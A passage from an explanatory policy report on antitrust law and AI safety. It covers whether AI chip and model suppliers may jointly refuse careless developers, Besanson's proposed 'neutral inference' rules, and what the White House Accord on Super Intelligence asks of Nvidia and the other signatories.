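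Congress has come close to granting AI companies an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But after Amodei's essay, lawmakers questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

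Guidance from the Justice Department looks more likely. The department is reportedly considering an update, and Stanley Woodward, who oversees its competition lawyers, has offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A 2014 statement already reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks. A chipmaker and a cloud company could probably rely on similar reasoning to warn each other about a new way to steal model weights. The statement doesn't cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases, and it would be an even weaker basis for agreeing to refuse a customer.

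Suppliers could also describe a planned condition to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable reply wouldn't stop customers from suing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and limits the damages they may owe. But Holland & Knight says the act would only partly protect agreements to slow AI.

A government can avoid much of this difficulty by imposing the condition itself, because suppliers that each obey the law don't need an agreement with one another. They may also lobby together for such a law. But they would then depend on the government to use its power well. Lau and colleagues report that when the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, lawmakers from both parties questioned its legal basis and a legal technology company sued. The department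 withdrew the order within weeks but reserved the right to reconsider.

### Would a duty to serve rivals block cautious refusals?

Some economists and lawyers worry more about suppliers that refuse too often than about those that refuse too rarely. Besanson proposes "neutral inference" rules for companies that sell access to AI models and also compete with their customers. A company would have to meet four requirements:

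- give competitors' applications about the same quality of service as its own
- keep records of how its assistant chooses between its own services and others'
- offer fair and equal terms to customers in similar situations
- explain any restricted model, admit everyone with a comparable need, and publish the conditions for wider release

The rules would apply only to companies with captive customers, broad businesses of their own and evidence of discrimination. That evidence could be a quality gap above 0.1, or a tier gap that exceeds 0.2 when multiplied by partner exclusivity, if transparency is inadequate. For example, a restricted model with a tier gap of 0.25 that 95% of paying customers can't use would score 0.24, which is above the 0.2 threshold. Besanson thought Google and OpenAI met every criterion in April 2026, but regulators would need proper measurements before acting on that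 assessment.

Besanson prefers such rules to breaking companies up, which would lose the savings from running several businesses together, and to ordinary competition cases, which can take five to ten years. The proposal allows a small gap in quality, perhaps 0.10 to 0.15, partly because tests of service quality are noisy and strict equality could discourage investment.

The strongest objection is that a duty to treat buyers alike could force a provider to serve a careless buyer. Besanson responds by exempting genuine safety restrictions that meet the requirement on restricted models.

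This exception suits a programme like Glasswing, but it covers restricted models, not a supplier refusing one customer an ordinary model. That refusal would fall under the equal-terms rule, and the outcome would depend largely on whether a careless developer and a careful one count as being in similar situations. The rule on service quality has a separate exception for preventing abuse, but a developer can neglect safety without abusing the service.

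Legal risk could also make providers too reluctant to refuse customers. Suppose a provider believes a customer is probably dangerous but would earn $5 million from serving it. If refusing carried a 20% chance of a $50 million fine, it would cost the provider an expected $15 million ($5 million in lost earnings plus $10 million in expected fines). Most of the harm from serving the customer would fall on other people, so the provider would be tempted to keep selling.

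Regulators could reduce this problem by accepting safety as a reason to treat customers differently and by letting a provider suspend service first and justify it soon afterwards. They could then punish providers that applied safety standards only to competitors. A quick review would also protect developers that had done nothing wrong, since losing access to a model for even a few months could ruin a small developer.

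### What the White House Accord asks of Nvidia

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its text. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. Each also agreed to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

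These duties apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models". Nvidia trains its own models, so it has promised to control and audit any that count as frontier models. The quoted text includes no promise about its chips, so Nvidia needn't ask whether a customer has an auditor and may keep selling to one that ignores the Accord. Each company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely", so responsibility for a customer's technology stays with the customer. The same applies to Google and SpaceX, xAI's parent company, when they rent out compute.

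The Accord has no penalties, and Gan finds that it wouldn't slow a race between labs. A developer that was refused supply could also turn to other suppliers. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. If Nvidia and Google used those meetings to agree that neither would supply a developer without an auditor, they would risk a boycott claim. Nvidia would face less legal risk if it adopted the condition on its own. The other five signatories have already promised to use an outside auditor, so the condition would mainly affect developers that haven't signed. If an audit cost $5 million, a large developer could easily afford it, but a start-up with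 $20 million in funding would have to spend a quarter of it before it could buy any chips.
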